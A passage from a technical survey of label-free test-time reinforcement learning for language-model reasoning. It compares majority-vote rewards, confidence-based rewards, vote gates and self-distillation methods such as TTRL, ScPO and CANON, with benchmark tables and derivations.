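| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
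| LMSI | 56.7 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| ScPO | 63.9 | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| Preference pairs from gold labels | 64.3 | 20.3 | – |

ScPO came within a percentage point of training on gold labels and beat LMSI on all three benchmarks. Weighting the pairs accounts for about one point of its final accuracy on each mathematics benchmark. ScPO also did better than training on pairs ranked by ArmoRM, a separate reward model trained on human-labelled mathematics. Training on those pairs raised accuracy on GSM8K to 50.1% and slightly lowered it on ZebraLogic.

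For mathematics, Prasad and colleagues used labelled development questions to choose the agreement threshold and the checkpoint, so those results did depend on some labels. ZebraLogic had no labelled development set, so they reused the number of training epochs that had worked best on MATH. They trained on the same ZebraLogic puzzles they tested on, but without the solutions.

ScPO also needs many questions. In the first round on MATH, only about 600 of the original training questions met the requirement that half the rollouts agree, so the roughly 1,200 problems the model wrote were important.

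### How GRPO turns votes into updates

ScPO builds its pairs once per round, whereas reinforcement learning draws new rollouts throughout training and takes a new vote each time. In TTRL, Zuo and colleagues combine GRPO with the majority-vote reward, which is the same $r_i$ as in LMSI. Some later methods, including *TTVS* (2026), keep this reward unchanged.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each rollout with the others for the same question. It computes an advantage,

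$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the $G$ rollouts in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. If five of eight agree, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each agreeing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.77, and each of the other three gets about −1.29. The truncated rollout counts as a disagreement here.

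Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Training then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{it} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{it},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

The ratio $\rho_{it}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. It starts at 1. A positive advantage pushes it up and a negative one pushes it down, and clipping removes the incentive to move it more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in that direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a rollout that agrees with the vote gets no further push once it is 20% more likely. Many implementations also add a KL penalty, as GATES does.

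In a rollout that answers 14, the correct early steps get the same −1.29 as the step that went wrong. Training can identify the wrong step only by comparing many rollouts.

For a vote share $s$, the two advantages are $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$ and $-\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$:

| Rollouts with the majority answer | Advantage if agreeing | Advantage otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
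| 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

A unanimous group gives no signal, because every reward equals the mean. The first row shows a worse problem, where all eight answers differ. The tie-breaking rule then picks one of them arbitrarily, and that rollout gets the largest positive advantage in the table. The upward push averaged over the group is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, so the plain reward reinforces an arbitrary answer with one vote in eight as strongly as a majority answer with seven.

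If the pseudo-label stays fixed and the rollouts have equal lengths, the first GRPO and LMSI updates on a question point in the same direction on average. GRPO's update is less noisy because it subtracts the mean reward. The larger practical difference is that GRPO keeps sampling from the model as it improves, while LMSI keeps training on rollouts from the original model.

### Results with a majority-vote reward

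TTRL samples 64 rollouts per question for the vote and trains on 32 of them. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate model on each benchmark's questions and tested it on the same questions, as CANON's transductive experiments later did. The table shows pass@1 before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
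| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH500 questions using the vote, it improved almost as much as when they used gold labels. Gains were much smaller on the science questions in GPQA, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell. Mistral-Nemo's score on AIME fell from 0.8% to zero.

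Some of the largest gains probably came from learning to finish an answer. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH500. On the easiest problems, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The untrained model had scored higher on problems of medium difficulty (36.3%) than on the easiest ones, so its low score on the easiest was not due to the mathematics. On the hardest problems, where learning to finish would help less, accuracy rose by 16.8 points.

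After training, a single rollout was often more accurate than the untrained model's vote, by more than 20 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to repeating the vote during training, since a better model produces better pseudo-labels. They also argue that wrong votes often do less harm than expected.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, independently developed nearly the same method. Their version, SRT (self-rewarded training), samples 32 rollouts for each of 16 questions, takes a vote among those with a readable answer and updates the model once before sampling again. It uses RLOO instead of GRPO. RLOO compares each reward with the mean of the others in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. If five of eight rollouts agree, each of the five gets an advantage of 1 − 4/7, or +0.43, and each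 of the other three gets 0 − 5/7, or −0.71.

SRT's main experiments are a harder test than TTRL's because they use different questions for training and testing. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and measured average pass@1 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At its best, SRT roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy with each training set. When trained on MATH or older AIME problems, it matched the peak accuracy of training with gold labels. When trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the accuracy achieved with gold labels, but its accuracy collapsed when training continued.

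Their results also cast doubt on Zuo and colleagues' explanation. When they took the votes only once, from the untrained model, and trained against those fixed answers, the model performed about as well as it did with repeated voting. New rollouts may therefore matter more than new pseudo-labels.

### Rewards that need no vote

A model's token probabilities offer another signal, which requires no final answers to count. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward what they call self-certainty. Their method, Intuitor, scores a rollout by how far the model's next-token distributions are from uniform:

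$$u(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_t\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\,p_t(v)\big).$$

$U$ gives every token in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ the same probability, and $p_t$ is the model's distribution at position $t$. RENT, by Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, uses negative entropy:

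$$R(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H(p_t), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

Both then use GRPO with these scores in place of $r_i$. Suppose the only possible tokens are a plus and a minus sign. When the two are equally likely, self-certainty is 0 and negative entropy is −0.69. The scores rise to 0.51 and −0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to 1.61 and −0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Negative entropy cannot exceed zero, but self-certainty grows without limit as the less likely token's probability approaches zero. Over a real vocabulary, self-certainty depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to the many tokens it would almost never write.

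EM-RL, as Zhao, Kang and colleagues describe it, rewards the negative sum of the entropies:

$$R(y) = -\sum_t H(p_t).$$

Summing token entropies instead of averaging them changes how length affects the reward. A 100-token rollout with an average entropy of 0.3 scores −30, and a 200-token rollout with an average of 0.2 scores −40. The shorter rollout scores higher here, but the longer one would score higher under RENT, which uses the average. A model could therefore raise its RENT reward by adding predictable text.

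Unlike a vote, these rewards give a signal even when all eight rollouts reach the same answer. The model will be more confident in some rollouts than in others, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into advantages of ordinary size. These differences may not reflect correctness. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that entropy in the last few tokens, around the final answer, tracked accuracy best, while entropy early in the response hardly tracked it.

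EMPO (entropy-minimised policy optimisation) returns to comparing answers. It groups rollouts into clusters with the same meaning and tries to lower the semantic entropy,

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of rollouts in cluster $c$. With five rollouts that answer 12, two that answer 14 and the truncated one in a cluster of its own, this is 0.90. If one of the 14s changed to 12, it would fall to 0.74.

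One way to lower semantic entropy is to reward each rollout with the share of rollouts in its cluster. GRPO would then give advantages of +0.76 for answering 12, −1.07 for answering 14 and −1.68 for the truncated rollout. The majority's advantage is almost the same as with the vote, but the minority clusters now get different advantages. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the majority-vote reward for discarding this kind of information. The paper proves that this reward cannot carry more information about correctness than the rollout itself. The same is true of any score computed from a rollout, so the theorem does not show how much the loss matters in practice.

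### Comparisons by the authors of confidence rewards

Zhao, Kang and colleagues tested a vote reward alongside their own, so their study is the closest thing to an independent check on the vote reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH's 7,500 training problems, with seven rollouts per problem, and changed only the reward. LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O test coding.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
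|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Gold labels | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training with the vote as the reward matched training with gold labels on MATH500 and came within a point of it on GSM8K. Rewarding self-certainty scored two to three points lower than the vote in mathematics but much higher in coding. Zhao, Kang and colleagues attribute the lead in coding to rewarding the whole response and not just its final answer. Intuitor's responses also grew much longer during training, while those of the model trained with the vote hardly did.

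Prabhudesai and colleagues compared rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Except on GSM8K, they trained and tested on the same questions.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Correct answer format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
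| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

Random rewards and a reward for format alone raised the average by 2.6 points, nearly half of TTRL's gain, so an untrained model is too weak a baseline for these methods. RENT's lead over TTRL comes from AIME, where ten points equal three of the 30 problems. Without AIME, RENT averages 65.4 and TTRL 65.6.

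### Comparisons by the authors of self-distillation methods

Gkountouras and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with seven label-free methods on the same 83 AMC problems. The last column is the mean score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, which were not used in training.

| Method | GPU-hours | AMC pass@1 | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 66.0 | 35.5 |
| ScPO | 1.0 | 66.4 | 35.9 |
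| LMSI | 1.4 | 66.5 | 35.3 |
| EMPO | 6.4 | 69.6 | 37.9 |
| TTRL | 8.1 | 70.3 | 37.7 |
| TTRL-Guard | 9.4 | 70.5 | 37.9 |
| SCRL | 9.8 | 71.0 | 37.9 |
| CANON | 1.2 | 76.5 | 40.3 |

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCRL, which, like TTRL-Guard, restricts the vote reward where the majority looks unreliable. The four reinforcement learning methods scored within 1.4 points of one another on AMC, so refining the reward made little difference there.

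TTRL and GRPO with gold labels used the same code and differed only in the reward, so comparing them best isolates the effect of wrong votes. Gold labels gave 71.7% after 60 steps, 1.4 points more than the vote. Wrong votes therefore explain little of CANON's 6.2-point lead over TTRL. The lead more likely reflects how much each method learns from a rollout, although the setups also differed in other ways. For example, TTRL trained with a limit of 3,072 tokens, while CANON trained with 4,608, the same limit as in the test.

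The 83 questions were too few for a fair test of ScPO and LMSI. The rollouts were unanimous on 44 of them, and on another 27 the most common answer had less than half of the votes. That left 12 pairs for ScPO, which was trained for one round. Prasad and colleagues used thousands of pairs and two rounds. LMSI trained on 1,661 rollouts, but as many as 1,408 of them may have come from the unanimous questions. Three epochs with new rollouts raised its score to 68.3%.

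Training on more questions narrowed the gap between TTRL and CANON. After training on the pool of 339 mathematics problems, TTRL scored 39.4% on AIME 2024, less than one problem behind CANON's 41.7%. It had reached 41.4% earlier in the run, but choosing that checkpoint would have required labels. TTRL used 34.5 GPU-hours.

Li and colleagues compared U-OPSD with TTRL, RENT and Intuitor, using the same questions and number of rollouts for each. In non-thinking mode, the three reward methods raised Qwen3-4B's five-benchmark average from 40.96 to between 41.77 and 42.45, a gain of at most 1.5 points. None improved Qwen3-8B, which started at 43.57 and ended between 42.97 and 43.54. In thinking mode, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 1.2 points. All these changes are within the 2.6-point variation between repeated tests of the untrained 4B model, and far smaller than U-OPSD's gains in non-thinking mode.

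These results differ greatly from TTRL's own. Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode from 26.9% to 46.7% on AIME 2024, while Li and colleagues, using the same reward, went from 27.5% to 27.2%. Zuo and colleagues trained on the 30 test problems themselves for 80 passes, with 64 votes per question on each pass, whereas Li and colleagues trained on other problems, with a budget set by U-OPSD's 150 updates and eight rollouts per question. Rewards that give one number per rollout may need more training than that. SRT peaked on DAPO after 400 to 600 steps, and in the CANON experiments GRPO with gold labels was still improving well after step 60.

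CANON and U-OPSD have the best results of any label-free method at small budgets, but each comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning method. No outside group has yet compared either method with a vote reward after tuning each separately and training it until it stopped improving. The experiments mostly used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none of these papers reports using such training for a commercial model.

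## How many samples to draw and which questions to skip

Whichever signal a trainer takes from the vote, they must choose how many rollouts to draw for each question and whether to use a gate, a rule that skips a question when too few rollouts agree. Drawing more rollouts takes more compute. A gate takes almost none but leaves fewer questions to learn from, and published results conflict on whether it helps.

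### Rollouts per question

Gkountouras and colleagues trained CANON on the 83 AMC problems, varying only the number of rollouts. The untrained model scored 66.0 on pass@1 and 83.1 on maj@32.

| Rollouts per question | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 after training | 73.0 | 75.3 | 76.5 | 76.1 |
| maj@32 after training | 83.1 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 85.5 |

Four rollouts gave two thirds of the full gain. Three repeat runs with 32 rollouts ended between 75.7 and 76.4, so the small differences among runs with 16 or more rollouts could be due to chance.

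CANON uses the same rollouts to vote on pseudo-labels and to train the student. Drawing four rollouts per question instead of 32 cuts the training set from 2,656 rollouts to 332, so the lower score could come from worse pseudo-labels or from less training data. Voting with 32 rollouts but training on only four of them would separate these two effects.

For U-OPSD on Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues measured a five-benchmark average of 56.99 with four rollouts and 57.10 with eight. The average rose another 4.7 points with twelve rollouts, then fell by about half that much with sixteen. Some improvement from more rollouts makes sense, because U-OPSD trains only on rollouts that disagree with the majority, and fewer than 10% of the readable ones do. If a model gives its majority answer 95% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one other answer is 19% with four rollouts, 34% with eight, 46% with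 twelve and 56% with sixteen. More rollouts therefore make more questions usable, but this does not explain the drop at sixteen. Each score is from the best checkpoint of a single run, so the peak at twelve may be partly luck.

Drawing more samples also helps little when the vote is used as a reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* tests TTRL with 32 votes per question, 16 of them used for training, and with 64 votes, 32 of them used for training. The larger budget raised Qwen2.5-3B's average from 33.1 to 34.6 but barely changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, which went from 41.6 to 41.4.

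The compute required depends much more on how often a method samples than on the size of each vote. CANON draws all its rollouts in one pass, for a total of 960 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 per problem on each of 80 passes, or 153,600 in total. On AMC, CANON with four rollouts per question also scored higher than TTRL, which reached 70.3 in the same experiments.

### Three experiments with a gate

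The table shows results from experiments that changed only the gate. GATES and CANON each compare results with and without a gate, and U-OPSD compares three thresholds.

| Method and test | Required vote share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GATES, held-out questions | None | 54.0 |
| | 4 of 8 | 62.0 |
| GATES, four benchmarks | None | 31.1 |
| | 4 of 8 | 35.4 |
| CANON, AMC | None | 76.5 |
| | 0.5 of 32 | 72.1 |
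| U-OPSD, five benchmarks | 0.3 of 8 | 58.59 |
| | 0.5 of 8 | 57.10 |
| | 0.9 of 8 | 44.40 |

GATES did better with a gate, CANON did better without one, and U-OPSD did best with the loosest gate. The 8-point difference on GATES's held-out questions is weaker evidence than its benchmark results, because it amounts to four questions out of 50. Accuracy fell on all four benchmarks when Stein and colleagues removed the gate.

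U-OPSD's low score at a threshold of 0.9 is weak evidence about strict gates in general. With eight rollouts, seven agreeing answers give a share of only 0.875, so a question passes only if all eight agree. That leaves no disagreeing rollouts to train on. If the code follows the published algorithm, this run had no training data, which would explain why it ended within a point of the untrained model's 43.57.

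That leaves the comparison between 0.3 and 0.5, which in practice means requiring three votes or four. In the small check of pseudo-labels, 94% of questions already passed at 0.5, so the looser gate could add at most the other 6%. The 1.5-point difference between single runs is also smaller than the spread of about 2.6 points that the u-OPSD model card reports for repeated tests of the untrained 4B model. U-OPSD therefore offers no good evidence for or against a moderate gate, and the remaining conflict is between GATES and CANON.

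### Why GATES and CANON disagree

Neither paper resolves the conflict, so the explanations here are inferences from the two designs.

The gate in GATES had few low-agreement questions to remove, because Stein and colleagues had already dropped every question on which fewer than five of eight teacher rollouts agreed, and the gate during training required only four. If the teacher gives its majority answer with probability 5/8, a new set of eight rollouts passes the gate 86% of the time. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the other filter in GATES, which discards individual rollouts that give a minority answer. Stein and colleagues do not say whether the run without a gate kept this filter, but that run's results closely resemble those from simply imitating every teacher rollout.

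Discarding minority rollouts makes sense when the student learns to reproduce the selected rollouts, as in GATES, because minority rollouts are usually wrong. In CANON, the teacher corrects the student's rollouts, including those in the minority, and leaving the minority rollouts out lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

A wrong solution should also do more harm when the student copies it than when only the teacher reads it. A GATES student that trains on a wrong majority learns every step of the faulty reasoning. CANON's teacher reads a wrong solution, but its prompt asks for a new one, and it only adjusts next-token probabilities in the student's text. On questions with a weak, wrong majority, CANON's students still improved by 2.6 points on average. However, imitating all the teacher's rollouts worked as well as GATES when the model always chose the most probable token, which counts against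 this explanation.

CANON's gate also removed the questions the model could learn the most from. On AMC, it skipped 27 questions, and most of the 56 it kept had unanimous votes. Across twelve pooled CANON runs, questions with a vote share below 0.5 made up 39% of the observations but about 62% of the total gain. The only group that training harmed was questions with a confident, wrong majority, and a gate at 0.5 lets all of them through.

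Finally, CANON was tested on the same questions it was trained on, so skipping a question gave up any direct improvement on it. GATES was tested on different questions. A gate might hurt CANON less when the aim is to improve on new questions, but Gkountouras and colleagues did not test this.

A gate also makes more mistakes when there are fewer rollouts. Suppose the model gives its most common answer 40% of the time. A gate that requires half the votes should skip this question, but with eight rollouts, that answer gets at least four votes 41% of the time. With 32 rollouts, it gets at least half the votes only about one time in six.

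### Weighting questions by their vote

PC-Dr.DPO, the method proposed in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, keeps questions with weak votes but makes smaller updates on them. It targets only chance errors in the vote, not questions where the model's most common answer would be wrong however many samples were drawn.

At each step, the method draws 32 rollouts per question and forms eight pairs, each with one rollout that gives the pseudo-label and one that does not. For pair $i$, let $\nu_i$ be the probability that the current model assigns to the preferred order under the DPO formula. With $n$ pairs and a vote share of $\kappa$, the loss for a question is

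$$-\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nu_i^{1/\beta}\right), \qquad \beta = 2\kappa.$$

A weak vote gives a small $\beta$, which shifts weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly and has less to learn from. For two pairs with $\nu$ equal to 0.8 and 0.4, the weighted average of $1-\nu$, which limits the size of the update, is 0.36 with a vote share of 7/8 and 0.28 with a share of 2/8. The weaker vote therefore lowers this limit by only a little over a fifth.

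Replacing the varying $\beta$ with a constant lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH500. The size of the AMC drop is surprising because the weighting can only affect updates after the first one in each step. Each step starts with the model as its own reference, so at that point every $\nu_i$ is one half and all pairs have equal weight whatever $\beta$ is.

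PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Of those 24, it was better in 18 and tied in four, and every method collapsed in the other two. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weighting, because PC-Dr.DPO also uses preference pairs, replays stored solutions and chooses its pseudo-labels differently. When choosing a pseudo-label, it favours the answer whose rollouts gained the most probability in the previous update, which may not be the majority answer.

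### Separate rules for right and wrong answers

*What If Consensus Lies?* proposes SCRL to address a weakness of GRPO, which gives agreeing rollouts the largest advantages when few of them agree. SCRL labels the majority answer as correct only if its vote share is at least 0.375 and its lead over the runner-up is more than 0.125. It labels an answer as wrong only if its vote share is below 0.125 and its average token entropy is at least as high as the average for the question, so a rare answer that the model reached confidently is not penalized.

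If $p_a$ is the vote share of answer $a$, $H_a$ the average entropy of its rollouts and $\bar{H}$ the average over all rollouts, each rollout that gives $a$ receives

$$R = p_a\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ positive}] + (p_a - 0.125)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ negative}] - 0.1\,(H_a - \bar{H}).$$

If 10 of 32 rollouts agree, a share of 0.31, SCRL gives no positive label, but an answer with two votes and high entropy still receives −0.06 before the last term. These rules need many rollouts. With only eight, an answer with a single vote already has a share of 0.125, so SCRL could never label any answer as wrong.

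SCRL still trains on questions to which it assigns no labels. On these questions, the only differences in reward come from the entropy term, which favors answers the model is more confident in. These differences are small, but GRPO enlarges them when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

With 32 votes per question, SCRL averaged 34.7 on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 33.1 for TTRL. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL led 49.3 to 41.6, but most of that lead came from Minerva, where TTRL's accuracy fell badly during training. Without Minerva, the lead is 2.8 points, mainly from a 10-point (three-problem) difference on AIME 2025.

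### Tracking whether the vote is stable

A vote share describes one set of rollouts, but methods that sample repeatedly can also see whether the majority answer keeps changing. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use this in TTRL-Guard. For each question, they compute a flip rate, the fraction of the last $W$ steps at which the majority answer changed:

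$$\mathrm{FR}_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_s \neq \hat{a}_{s-1}].$$

TTRL-Guard adds three rules to TTRL:

- It gives a question less weight when its flip rate is high, with further reductions for some questions with very strong majorities.
- While the flip rate is high, it gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
- It randomly skips updates on questions whose answer was once contested but now has a high average vote share, up to a quarter of the questions at each step.

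Unlike an ordinary vote-share threshold, the skipping rule skips questions where agreement is strong. It can therefore exclude some of the confident but wrong majorities that a threshold would accept. It will also skip questions where the majority is correct, since the two cases look the same without labels.

The weighting rule is harder to justify. Lin and colleagues say in their abstract that it reduces weight when the flip rate declines, but their main formula reduces it when the flip rate is high. In one of their analyses, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples during periods with a high flip rate and in 3.3% after the rate had collapsed. The formula thus weakens training when the correct answer is most common.

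Lin and colleagues also tested SCOPE, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Beyond Majority Voting*. SCOPE weights each vote by the model's average confidence across the steps of the rollout. It then divides the rollouts into subgroups and gives each subgroup a pseudo-label from a random resample of all the votes. If one answer is far ahead, every subgroup gets the same label. If the vote is close, different subgroups may reward different answers, which reduces the effect of a narrow win.

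The table gives the average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH500.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| TTRL with weighting | 27.1 | 44.6 | 58.6 |
| TTRL with minority rewards | 27.6 | 44.1 | 59.5 |
| TTRL with skipping | 26.8 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
| TTRL-Guard (all three) | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |
| SCOPE | 29.6 | 42.0 | 59.5 |

Each rule helped on all three models, and together they added between 2.1 and 5.1 points. The two AIME sets, with 30 problems each, make up half of every average, so a few problems can move these figures noticeably. SCOPE did well on two models but scored slightly below TTRL on Qwen2.5-7B. In their AMC comparison, Gkountouras and colleagues found that SCRL and TTRL-Guard scored less than a point above TTRL. They note that TTRL-Guard's released code applied only the weighting in their setting, so they did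 not test its other two rules.

### Matching the rule to the training signal

Removing minority answers is sensible for methods that imitate whole rollouts, such as GATES and LMSI. A gate at about half the votes is a reasonable default if there are plenty of questions, but with few questions it can leave almost nothing to train on. When Gkountouras and colleagues ran a second round of ScPO on AMC with a threshold of 0.7, only three preference pairs remained, and accuracy was 66.0%, the same as before training.

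CANON should run without a gate on competition-style math questions. It achieves nearly all of its gain with 16 to 32 rollouts, and four are a good choice when compute is scarce. For U-OPSD, eight rollouts with a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 are adequate, and twelve are worth trying. The threshold must leave room for disagreement, so with eight rollouts it cannot exceed 7/8.

The theoretical case for caution with weak votes is strongest when the reward is a majority vote, because GRPO would otherwise amplify them. SCRL's thresholds are a simple starting point, with at least 32 votes so that the vote shares are fine-grained enough to use. Flip rates can be measured only when a method votes on the same question many times, so a single pass of CANON can't use them.

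On questions like those in GPQA, raising the threshold is a poor remedy. For Llama-3-8B, a stricter gate would have kept the worst labels.

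## Why scattered wrong labels do little harm

Gates and weights limit the influence of wrong pseudo-labels, but training can succeed even when most pseudo-labels are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics questions with a majority-vote reward. At the first step, the majority answer was right on only 34% of the questions. After 20 steps, pass@1 on the 134 hardest problems in MATH500 rose from 18.5% to 37.4%. Some of that gain probably came from the model giving readable answers more often, but maj@64 also rose, from 50.3% to 58.5%.

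This is puzzling because a vote adds no information about its own question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* points out that more samples cannot correct the model's most common answer if it is wrong. Yet training corrected wrong majorities on questions the model had never practised. Of the 134 test problems, 66 had a wrong majority at the start, and 13 of those (19.7%) had a right one after 20 steps, whereas resampling alone corrected a wrong majority in only 7.3% of cases. Three of the 68 right majorities became wrong after training. The model must have learned something useful from other questions.

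### One update for many questions

GRPO updates one set of weights with the summed gradients from a batch of questions. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step, with 16 rollouts each. To see how much a question's own label matters, they took a small step along one question's gradient and measured how much the model's output changed on that question and on others. The output changed only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much on that question as on the others. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient therefore accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it.

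The first training batch contained 76 questions with a wrong majority and at least one correct rollout. By a first-order estimate, the batch update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The other questions in the batch pushed the model towards the right answer almost exactly as strongly as they would have with gold labels, and a question's own wrong label had little effect.

Even when the label is wrong, most of the rewards can still be correct. Suppose the correct answer is 14 and one of eight rollouts gives it, two answer 12, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. The pseudo-label is then 12, and three rewards are wrong because the two rollouts that answered 12 are rewarded and the one that answered 14 is not. The other five rollouts correctly receive a reward of 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards,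 cites a measurement from TTRL in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

The remaining wrong rewards can do two kinds of damage. They can make the update smaller, or they can turn it in a different direction. Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the update that gold labels would give on a batch, and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update from majority answers on the same rollouts. Projecting the second onto the first gives

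$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp, \qquad \beta = 1 - \frac{\langle G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{gold}}\rangle}{\|G_{\text{gold}}\|^2},$$

where $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to $G_{\text{gold}}$. Wilson and colleagues call $\beta$ the shrinkage. The misdirection is the relative size of the perpendicular part, $R = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{gold}}\|$. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is then

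$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + R^2}}.$$

If $R$ is zero, the cosine is 1 for any $\beta$ below 1, so shrinkage alone works like a lower learning rate. Misdirection, however, changes what the model learns.

Suppose training moves the model across a map. Every question pushes it one unit north, and the 40% of questions with wrong labels each also push it two units east or west. These sideways pushes mostly cancel if the errors are unrelated, but they may all point east if the errors have a common cause.

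| Questions | Push north | Typical sideways push, unrelated errors | Angle from north | Sideways push, all east | Angle from north |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 22° | 8 | 39° |
| 100 | 100 | 12.6 | 7° | 80 | 39° |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 2° | 800 | 39° |

The share of wrong labels is the same throughout. If each wrong label also reduced the northward push by half a unit, 100 questions would push the update north by 80 units, a shrinkage of 0.2. If the errors were unrelated, the update would still point within about 9° of north.

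The cancellation follows from how vectors add. For error vectors $v_1, \dots, v_B$,

$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i v_i \cdot v_i + \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} v_i \cdot v_j.$$

When the errors are unrelated, the products in the last sum average out to zero. The squared length then grows in proportion to $B$, so the length grows with its square root. When the vectors have typical length $s$ and an average alignment $\rho$ between pairs, the formula becomes

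$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big).$$

Once $B$ is well above $1/\rho$, the shared part dominates and the length grows in proportion to $B$. Now let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions have wrong labels. With the subscript $e$ for the perpendicular errors and $g$ for the gold gradients, the misdirection is

$$R^2 = \frac{\varepsilon\, s_e^2\,\big[1 + \rho_e(\varepsilon B - 1)\big]}{s_g^2\,\big[1 + \rho_g(B - 1)\big]}.$$

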